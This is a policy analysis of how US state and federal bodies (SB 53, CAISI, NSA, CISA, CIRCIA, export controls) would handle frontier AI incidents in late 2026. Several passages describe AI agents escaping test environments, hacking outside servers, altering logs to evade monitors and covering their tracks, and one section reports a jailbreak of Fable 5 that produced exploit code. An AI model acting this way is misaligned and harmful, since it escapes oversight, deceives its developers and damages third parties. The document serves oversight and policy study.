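In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a team to challenge state AI laws in court. The attorney general announced the team on 9 January 2026. In October the department folded the team's work into a broader Super Intelligence Task Force, which also coordinates the civil lawsuits the department brings over AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the department would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. A conflict with a federal statute is hard to argue while Congress has passed none on the subject.

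Congress could override the states directly. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, two House members, one from each party, published a draft bill in June 2026 that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", which would probably cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Other federal bills would mandate incident reporting, independent audits or ways to shut down dangerous systems, but Tam notes that none of these has become law.

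SB 53 allows a less hostile arrangement. The Office of Emergency Services can recognise federal rules or guidance on incident reporting that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and developers could then comply with California law by following them. If Michael's standards turn out to be strict enough, a company might need to file only once. On 18 November, California also published recommendations for further safety legislation, including ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

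### An example: a break-in that hurts nobody

Suppose a large Californian developer is testing an unreleased frontier model's hacking skills in early December 2026. The test environment is meant to have no internet connection, but the agent finds a way online, uses a leaked password to enter a furniture retailer's server, copies some files and disconnects. The developer discovers this two days later. Nobody is injured, and the retailer loses a few thousand dollars in staff time.

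The event is plainly a control incident under the US agencies' definition. Whether the developer must tell any government is another matter.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Effect in this example |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No report, unless the agent's deception meets the fourth category; then 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | No report in December; probably none in January either |
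| Illinois SB 315 | State law, with audits from 2028 | Probably no report, since the harm is small |
| White House statement of 9 October | No statutory force | The task force expects immediate notice |
| Key practices of 16 October | Voluntary | The agencies invite a report to CAISI and the NSA |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No notice to government |

The first three of SB 53's categories do not apply, because there was no death, injury or catastrophe. The fourth covers deception, and whether it applies depends on details that the developer may not know yet. The agent may have used deception to get round the developer's controls if it altered its logs so that the monitors would miss the connection, but not if it only used an existing gap. The exception for tests would not clearly excuse the developer, because this test was meant to provoke hacking, not deception. The deception would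 also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which an attack on a furniture retailer may not do.

This uncertainty also arises in real cases. Investigators found that OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks during the attack on Hugging Face, according to IBTimes UK. A prosecutor could argue that the agents were deceiving their developer, while OpenAI could reply that they were hiding from Hugging Face, or that the attack did not show a catastrophic risk. The developer judges such questions first, and if it decides not to report, the attorney general can contest that decision only after learning of the event some other way.

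Even if the developer has no reporting duties, state data-breach laws could require the retailer to notify any customers whose personal data was in the files, and sometimes a state official. But the retailer would first have to detect the break-in, and its notice would probably describe an unknown intruder. CIRCIA, the federal law on reporting cyber incidents to CISA, is meant for operators of critical infrastructure, so it would not cover a furniture shop.

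If the same agent had entered a hospital's server and interfered with equipment that keeps patients alive, the developer might have only 24 hours to report the incident under SB 53. A loss of control that injured a patient would certainly be a critical safety incident. It is less clear that the 24-hour rule covers an agent that has endangered patients but not yet injured any, since the rule applies only to critical safety incidents. The developer could therefore have no duty to warn urgently until after the first injury, when a warning is much less useful.

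### Voluntary reports or a federal duty

Those who favour voluntary reporting want companies to speak early and frankly. Clayton argues for a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue that keeps the government informed without holding developers back. A company that fears a lawsuit may ask its lawyers to limit what it puts in writing, or delay reporting until it is sure of the facts. Near-misses are especially easy to keep quiet, and engineers may learn as much from them as from real break-ins. For similar reasons, the task force discussed in November how infrastructure companies could report cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences. Michael warned that without a framework the public trusts, "535 legislators" might write a law that could kill the industry.

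Mandatory reporting could also discourage companies from monitoring their agents. SB 53's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that watches its agents less closely will have fewer incidents to report. Penalties for late reports would strengthen the incentive to watch less closely unless the law also required adequate monitoring.

The case for a federal duty starts with the companies' record. In a letter dated 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked Senate leaders for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. They wrote that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losses of control involving unreleased models, and that companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary. They also asked Congress to let states go beyond any federal minimum. In *The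 Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) argues that states have a political opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens unless Congress acts.

Voluntary reporting is also unfair, because a developer that reports an embarrassing accident gets bad publicity while a rival that had the same accident can stay silent. Requiring every developer to report would remove the rival's advantage. The requirement would also specify whom to tell, which each company had to decide for itself in the events of 2026.

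Compulsory and voluntary reporting could work together. A short notice could be compulsory for any control incident that reaches an outside organisation, such as the furniture retailer, while developers could still report near-misses voluntarily, with some protection from penalties. This seems better than either approach alone, because the outside organisation has an interest in knowing about the incident whether or not the developer wants to discuss it. A compulsory notice would have done little to shorten the delays of 2026, but it would have done more to inform people across government and give them all the same account. Hoefer similarly argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record.

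A bill like this may have a chance in the Congress that meets in January 2027. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could win very large majorities, though he says the evidence is less clear than for some other measures. Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate with every member voting, so supporters would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

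## Checking what a model can do: CAISI, the NSA and voluntary testing

If a warning about a frontier model reached Washington, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would most likely check whether it was true. It has agreements with five large developers and has tested unreleased models before, so it could probably start within days. The NSA knows more about hacking, and since June 2026 its director has decided which models are good enough at it to need special handling. Neither office can make a developer hand over a model.

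### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024 the institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, it would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute would suggest safety improvements.

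Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and by then had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists several terms that would help in an emergency. CAISI can assess a model after release as well as before, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block. The announcements mention no deadline for providing a model and no penalty for declining.

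CAISI can also call on other agencies through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group it chairs. The group's founding members included the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. CAISI would need these agencies if, for example, a model produced instructions for growing a pathogen and someone had to judge whether the instructions would work.

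Meta is not among the five developers in the announcements, so CAISI might have to negotiate with it before testing one of its closed models. Models with freely downloadable weights are easier to test, because CAISI can run them without anyone's permission. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that CAISI has already evaluated DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model.

### What CAISI lacks

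CAISI cannot make a developer hand over a model or its records. It also cannot order a company to stop training or selling a model, impose a fine or make a binding rule. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it.

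CAISI is also small. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, UK AISI. Transformer's figure for 2026 was about $15 million because it included half of a two-year government loan. Transformer also reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

Congress has not written CAISI's duties into law, so an administration can easily rearrange the centre. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and in November the head of NIST was still running the centre as acting director.

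In June the administration also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, which Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials behind the instruction. It was supposed to apply while the government carried out a new executive order, but AP found in November that CAISI was still not publishing. A hospital or a state government could therefore learn what CAISI had found about a model only if somebody told it privately.

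Good test results may not affect decisions either. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's restricted model only days before it went offline in June, but Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little effect on the decision. A group of White House and cabinet officials debated the matter, and business leaders joined in.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The order that interrupted CAISI's publishing gave the NSA a leading role in judging how skilled models are at cyberattacks. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for testing a model's cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

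The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray stressed in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The order requires the agencies to consult NIST on the benchmark but does not mention CAISI.

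The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access to it and help choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. (A separate part of the order created a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.)

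The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to those other partners. Press accounts often shorten this to "30 days before release", which makes the access sound later than the order allows. If the partners got a model a month before the public, the government could see it two months before the public.

Under clause 3(c), this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer therefore does not violate the order by not submitting its model, and the NSA's designation does not by itself stop a release. But the clause does not affect the government's powers under other laws. Later in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict a frontier model.

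The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not reach the threshold if it was mediocre at hacking.

The NSA would also have to ask a developer for a model before testing it, though it is probably a better judge than CAISI of whether the model could break into a well-defended network. Its AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations, and under a national security memorandum that accompanied the order, the centre must build partnerships with willing companies, according to Horizon. These could include joint exercises in which specialists attack an AI system to find its weaknesses.

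### What remains secret

The order made the benchmark classified. It did not require the government to publish the voluntary framework, and the White House chose not to. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials said on 3 August they had finished the framework on time, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. They briefed leading AI companies the next day. Several had not seen the details before the meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

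Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and present a national security risk, but defines neither phrase clearly. Several officials would share the review. The framework appears to leave out models with freely available weights, and the companies that make them were unsure whether they could submit one. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that it is also unclear who counts as a trusted partner and whether an allied government could be one.

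During the 30-day review, the model would reportedly stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. This could matter a good deal in an emergency. Nolan took the limits to cover the developer's own staff, which would reduce the risk of an accident inside the company while officials ran their tests. The restrictions would not apply to a developer that had not volunteered its model.

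Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated in private. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that the public could see and question the agency's work.

Keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable, since a developer could train a model to do well or badly on published tests, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the government. The case for keeping the procedure secret is much weaker. A small developer with an alarming test result needs to know whom to call and what will happen to its model, and neither fact would help an attacker.

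### CAISI and the White House

On 8 November, AP reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. AP did not name the office.

An earlier report may describe the same change. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported, citing The Information, that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

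The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISI. In a statement, it cited the Super Intelligence Force and the study of AI risks that Trump had commissioned, and promised continued American leadership in AI. It did not confirm or deny the new reporting line.

Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Direct contact with decision-makers is an advantage when a response is needed within hours. But informal contact may leave no record of who received a warning and when, and as long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders would struggle to notice if a finding went missing.

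### Where a worrying result would go

Suppose that in early December 2026 CAISI tests an unreleased model with its safeguards removed and finds that it can break into a water utility's control systems without human help. The testers would repeat the test and probably ask NSA specialists to confirm the result. CAISI would then tell the developer, since the agreements include feedback.

CAISI would also want to tell someone in government who could act, and several offices have a claim to the news:

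| Office | Reason to tell it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Secretary | CAISI is part of his department | Press the developer; involve BIS |
| NSA | Its director designates covered models | Designate the model |
| CISA | It helps protect water utilities | Warn the utilities |
| BIS | It runs export controls | Require a licence for exports |
| Kratsios and Cairncross | CAISI's leaders reportedly answer to them | Take it to the president's staff |
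| Super Intelligence Force | It coordinates federal work on AI | Put public pressure on the developer |

No published rule specifies which of these offices must receive the result, or how quickly. The order directs officials to share their cyber assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't specify how to pass an urgent finding through the government. TRAINS includes specialists from many of the relevant agencies, but its published role is research and joint testing. The secret framework or an internal instruction may well contain a rule. If not, CAISI's acting director would have to decide whom to tell, and might reasonably call the Commerce Secretary while a colleague on secondment from another agency called someone else.

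Even if the NSA heard about the result at once and designated the model, the developer could decline to delay its release. If the result concerned biology instead of hacking, the designation would not apply, and CAISI would have to find someone to tell among health, energy and security officials. If the developer's own staff had discovered it, CAISI might never hear of it.

The incidents of 2026 provide little evidence that the system works better in practice than on paper. AP observed that CAISI kept a low profile on safety testing even as companies disclosed their models' part in cyberattacks. After the Hugging Face break-in, the only outsiders known to have investigated at OpenAI were those the company had invited.

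### Whether CAISI should have legal powers

The main reason to give CAISI legal powers is that developers have the most to lose from a test when the government most needs one. After an alarm, test results could delay a valuable product or provide evidence for a lawsuit. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) that voluntary sharing would probably not be enough once developers had more to lose from transparency. It recommended making CAISI the government's lead agency for AI risks and preparing a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case the voluntary system failed.

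The argument against letting CAISI block releases is that developers cooperate because it cannot punish them. They lend it unreleased models without safeguards, and their engineers can explain odd results, help that a legal demand might not secure. If CAISI could block a release, a developer might send its model later and have lawyers answer the questions. OpenAI's campaign for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities gives this argument some support, because it suggests that the company was comfortable with a tester that had no power over it. Analysts quoted by the Wall Street Journal thought that companies might change their release plans if they feared that national security officials would judge a model too risky. David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment whichever office ran it.

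But this argument assumes that it is safe for a developer to let a powerless office test its models. That became hard to believe in June 2026, when CAISI's own department restricted Anthropic's models days after CAISI had apparently tested one of them. CAISI's results may have had little to do with the restrictions, but a cautious company lawyer would not count on that. Keeping CAISI powerless therefore does less to encourage developers to be frank than it used to.

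A narrow power would avoid much of the difficulty. After a serious alarm, CAISI could require temporary access to the model and order that relevant records be kept. Another office would decide whether to restrict the model, and routine testing would stay voluntary. Even to use this narrow power well, CAISI would need more money for staff and computers to test models.

The bills that Transformer described would not go that far. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write CAISI's existing role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether it needs more authority. A larger draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI oversee licensed auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire these auditors but would not have to follow their recommendations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for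 Law and AI expects interest in strengthening CAISI to surge after "some scary thing happens". If Congress waits until then, CAISI would have to handle that first emergency with the powers it has now.

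## Containing an AI-enabled cyberattack in the United States

When an AI agent breaks into a company's network, the company's own security staff have to contain it. The FBI can pursue whoever is behind the attack, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, can help the victim and warn others. But in early December 2026 CISA had no power to make a private company disconnect a machine, install a fix or switch off an agent. A 2022 law will require many companies to report serious attacks to CISA, but the rule implementing it was still under White House review.

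### The federal response plan

Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016, divides the federal response to a cyberattack among three agencies. The Justice Department, mainly through the FBI, investigates the attackers and tries to disrupt them. The Department of Homeland Security, through what is now CISA, helps the victim remove the intruder and looks for other organizations at risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence to both. The victim stays in charge of its own network. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan of December 2016 sets out the details.

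The agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for a significant incident, which is one likely to do demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public safety. They formed one in December 2020, after the security company FireEye discovered that hackers had tampered with widely used network software made by SolarWinds. The group's members plan together and share information, but the group does not change their legal powers.

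These documents may no longer apply unchanged. A president can replace such a directive without announcing it, and CISA may have finished the new plan it released in draft in December 2024. But the roles Horizon described in June 2026 still matched the directive, with the FBI leading investigations of intrusions and CISA running the defence of civilian government networks. The 2016 arrangement is therefore the best available guide.

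The arrangement in the 2016 documents works reasonably well when criminals are directing an agent, because there is a culprit to find and a victim to help. If the agent has strayed from a developer's test, the developer's engineers are best able to stop it, but the documents give AI developers and CAISI no specific role. A coordination group could invite them, but only after someone had identified the developer.

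### Finding and stopping the attacker

Suppose in early December 2026 an AI agent on rented cloud computers breaks into the systems of a large, privately owned food-processing company and begins to tamper with its refrigeration controls. The staff would disconnect the controls and disable the accounts the agent had used. They could then call either the FBI or CISA, since the directive requires whichever agency hears first to notify the others quickly.

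The FBI would try to trace the traffic to the cloud company hosting the agent. That company can close the account for breaking its terms of service, which is probably the fastest way to stop the agent. If it refuses, the FBI needs a court order. In 2021 a court even allowed the FBI to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned Microsoft email servers without asking the owners first. But such an operation takes time to prepare, and the agent may have copied its tools elsewhere by then.

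A foreign server is harder to reach. In August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that lets federal law enforcement use cyber tools to disrupt foreign criminal organisations that attack Americans. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) says that a national coordination centre will run the operations, under one director from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, with help from private companies. These powers could be useful against a gang that runs agents from abroad, but they would be poorly suited to stopping a runaway agent with no criminal organisation behind it.

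The same is true of Trump's June order on AI and cybersecurity, which tells the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers or steal data, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). If the attack on the food processor turned out to come from a developer's misconfigured test, the most useful thing the FBI could do that day would be to call the developer.

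### What CISA can order

Under a 2014 law on federal information security, CISA can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies on behalf of the Secretary of Homeland Security, and emergency directives when a threat is urgent. The directives can take effect quickly. On 13 December 2020, the day FireEye made the SolarWinds hack public, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected software. In June 2026 it directed them to fix software flaws in order of risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

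The same power would probably cover an AI agent that became dangerous inside government networks. In 2017 the department used a binding directive to make agencies remove all products of the Russian security company Kaspersky, and an order to disconnect a particular AI agent would be similar. But CISA's directives do not apply to military and intelligence systems, and an agency can only disconnect AI agents it knows about. The AI INSIGHT Act, one of the bills ExecutiveGov describes, would have CISA help agencies identify the AI agents on their networks, limit each one's access and shut it off if necessary.

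CISA can offer the food processor a team of specialists, recommend a fix and publish a warning, as it did on 30 November, but private companies are free to ignore its advice. It has a narrow power to subpoena internet providers for the names of customers with vulnerable equipment, so that it can warn them, but it cannot make those customers repair anything. Some industries have regulators with stronger powers. After a ransomware attack closed the Colonial fuel pipeline in 2021, for example, the Transportation Security Administration imposed security rules on pipeline operators. No federal regulator has a comparable general power over AI developers.

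CISA also has fewer people to send than it used to. Horizon reports that by June 2026 the agency had lost about a third of its staff in a year, had no Senate-confirmed director and was on its third acting one. A commentator quoted by CPO Magazine put the cuts at roughly a thousand people, whose work included threat briefings and incident coordination. Neither figure is an official count, but the two are consistent, since CISA had a little over 3,000 employees at the start of 2025. In November its top cybersecurity official was also serving in an acting role.

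The staff losses matter more because CISA relies on persuasion. Errol Weiss, the security chief of Health-ISAC, which healthcare organisations use to exchange warnings, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing* (2025) that the federal cuts had removed people whom security professionals knew and trusted. A company under attack may well hesitate to share its logs with a stranger. House Republicans have proposed a pilot programme to bring AI specialists into CISA from universities, national laboratories and companies, but they would need time to build the same relationships.

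### Compulsory reports under CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is meant to end CISA's dependence on voluntary reports. A company covered by the law would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. It would also have to send updates as it learned more.

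If CISA suspects that a covered company has failed to report, it can ask for the information. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA can issue a subpoena, and if the company ignores the subpoena, the Attorney General can take it to court. A company could withhold the information for weeks, so the subpoena is more useful for reconstructing an attack than for stopping one.

None of this applied in early December 2026. CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024, which gave it a legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule. It missed that deadline and a later target of September 2026. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes some of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. Industry had also complained about the rule's cost, breadth and overlap with other reporting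 duties. CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October, and it was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that it will take effect early in 2027.

The final text is not public, so its scope can only be judged from the proposal. The proposal would cover companies in any of 16 sectors, including energy, health, food, finance and information technology, if they are too big to count as small businesses. It would also cover some small ones. In 2024 CISA estimated the total at about 316,000 organisations. "Critical infrastructure" here includes commercial services, so a large furniture chain might be covered, although a single shop would not.

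The proposed rule would cover the food processor and give it three days to report the attack to CISA. The rule was not in force in December 2026, so the company could choose to say nothing. Companies in some industries already had other reporting duties. Banks, for instance, must tell their federal regulator about serious incidents within 36 hours.

### When the attacker is a developer's own agent

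CIRCIA would help much less in revealing that a developer had lost control of an agent. Its duty falls on a company that "experiences" a covered incident, which National Law Review describes as one that actually jeopardises information or an information system "without lawful authority". If an agent leaves its developer's servers and breaks into the food processor, the food processor experiences the incident. On the natural reading of the proposal, the developer would not have to report it, despite having caused it.

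A developer can experience an incident too, if the agent compromises the developer's own systems while escaping. Large AI developers would probably be covered companies, because information technology is one of the 16 sectors. An agent that seized administrator-level control of an internal server, as one of OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in, arguably jeopardised that server without authority. The developer could reply that it had started the agent itself and asked it to hack. CIRCIA protects ordinary security testing by excluding incidents that someone causes in good faith at the request of the system's owner, but this would be a weak defence if nobody had asked the agent to touch that server. The incident would also have to be substantial, and a developer that took one machine offline for an afternoon could argue that its incident was not.

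| Event | Who would have to report under the proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Criminals use an agent to break into a large food processor | The food processor |
| A developer's agent strays from a test and breaks into the food processor | The food processor; probably not the developer |
| The agent takes over an important server inside its developer | Arguably the developer, if the incident is substantial |
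| The agent breaks into a small company outside the rule's scope | Nobody |
| A test shows that a model could carry out such attacks | Nobody |

In the second case, CISA would get a prompt report from a company that did not know an AI developer was involved. The report might still be useful, because in November CISA added questions to its reporting form about the attacker's techniques, using a standard vocabulary so that its analysts can match reports from different victims. If an agent attacked several companies in the same way, analysts could notice the pattern. But someone would then have to connect the pattern with a developer, and the developer would have no duty under CIRCIA to help.

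The final rule could fix this by requiring a developer to report when its agent compromises a covered company. But Congress wrote the 2022 act's reporting duty for companies that suffer incidents, so the act probably doesn't allow this requirement, and a new law would be safer.

### Passing warnings between companies

Once one victim understands an attack, other companies need the details quickly. Several industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), such as Health-ISAC, that passes warnings among its member companies. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended one for AI. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*, the Department of Homeland Security would lead this AI-ISAC with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the centre would share information about AI-related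 threats across all critical infrastructure.

There is no clear sign that the AI-ISAC was operating by December 2026. If it had been, it would have been a natural place for a developer to describe how its escaped agent behaves, so that possible victims could look for signs of that behavior.

The White House launched the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities in July as Gold Eagle, which the Treasury runs with CISA and the Defense Department. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) explains how it is supposed to work. AI models now find flaws faster than people can sort through them, and several companies may report the same one. Gold Eagle checks the reports, removes duplicates and passes the real flaws to those who can fix them, through a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used.

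In a 14 August fact sheet, CISA described the clearinghouse as a layer that sorts reports for the existing platform, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) considered a substantial reduction in its scope. Participation is voluntary, and in a July brief the think tank FDD (2026) warned that companies would withhold information if sharing it exposed them to lawsuits, antitrust claims or embarrassment.

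Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws, could help if the agent had used an unknown flaw in a common product. The victim or the agent's developer could report the flaw, and the product's maker could fix it for everyone. But Gold Eagle would not alert anyone that an agent was loose, and fixing flaws does little against an agent that logs in with a stolen password.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

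Much of this sharing rests on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency. It protects companies from lawsuits over sharing technical details of threats and defences with each other and with the government. It also lets them monitor their own networks for attacks in ways that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. A developer could probably rely on the law when passing on the internet addresses and methods its agent used, but it would still be answerable for the break-in itself.

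As of early December 2026, the cyber information-sharing law was due to expire on 11 December, and Congress had not settled its future. The law first lapsed for about six weeks from the end of September 2025, and *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports a second lapse since then.

The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI. The Senate failed to open debate on its own version in July, by a vote of 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Negotiators have considered attaching the defence bill to a temporary funding measure, but Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports fears that the bill could fail for the first time in decades. The funding measure, which would run into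 late March, was also undecided when The Ritz Herald published *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026).

A short extension seems most likely, because Congress used a funding measure to revive the law in November 2025. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has opposed a long extension and insists on adding a provision about speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, which may make a long extension easier to pass.

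The harm from a lapse is less certain than the industry's letters to Congress suggest. Weiss saw almost no change in sharing among Health-ISAC's members when the law lapsed in 2025. But he saw organisations become less willing to share with the federal government, and he thought they received less from the FBI and CISA in return. This is one person's view of one industry, and he gave the staff cuts as another cause. If he is right, companies would keep warning each other after 11 December, but CISA would receive less information from them while it still had no compulsory reports to rely on.

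### The November advice on liability

A company may also keep quiet because it fears its regulator. On 12 November the Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies to ease their policies on liability for cyber incidents. Accounts differ on who would benefit.

Geller writes in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force wants regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. The statement he quotes refers to organisations that had "reasonable protections in place" until recently, which describes victims such as the food processor.

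The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, relaying a Bloomberg report, presents the advice as a way to get AI companies to report serious security incidents. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the relief should last 12 months and might be extended. This account also presents the advice as a retreat from the task force's October warning to developers. A third account, from a government spokesperson in CNA, mentions helping critical infrastructure providers come forward without fear of legal consequences, but doesn't say how long the relief would last.

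The advice most likely protects companies that suffer attacks. Geller quotes the statement itself, and the spokesperson's description agrees with it. Even the official's reasoning in the Bloomberg report, that the standards regulators apply after a cyber incident may be out of date, fits a company that was hacked better than one whose agent did the hacking. An AI developer could benefit as a victim, for example if a foreign group used agents to break into its servers. The advice probably doesn't cover a developer whose own agent attacked someone else, and a lawyer would be unwise to rely on it in that case.

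The advice is not binding, whoever it covers. A federal regulator can still bring a case, and state attorneys general and injured customers can still sue. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 September some senators from both parties argued for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that others misuse or that go rogue.

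Relief for victims and liability for developers are compatible. A food processor with sensible defences could not have prevented a developer's mistake, and punishing it would mostly discourage other victims from reporting attacks. The developer chose how to run the test and is in the best position to make the next one safer. However, a company expecting leniency may put off expensive repairs, and 12 months is long enough for that to matter. Regulators could reduce this risk by limiting relief to companies that had kept up with known fixes and had reported the attack within, for example, the 72 hours that CIRCIA will eventually require.

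## Restricting a dangerous model before it has done harm in the United States

In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model offline for the first time, using export controls. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give foreigners access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order restricted only foreigners' access, but Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful. No federal law clearly lets the government stop a model that only Americans use, or one that its developer has never shared outside the company.

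### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend their systems. The US and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank.

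Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem by telephone. Fortune (2026) explains that Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger that AI-powered attacks posed to the financial system. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

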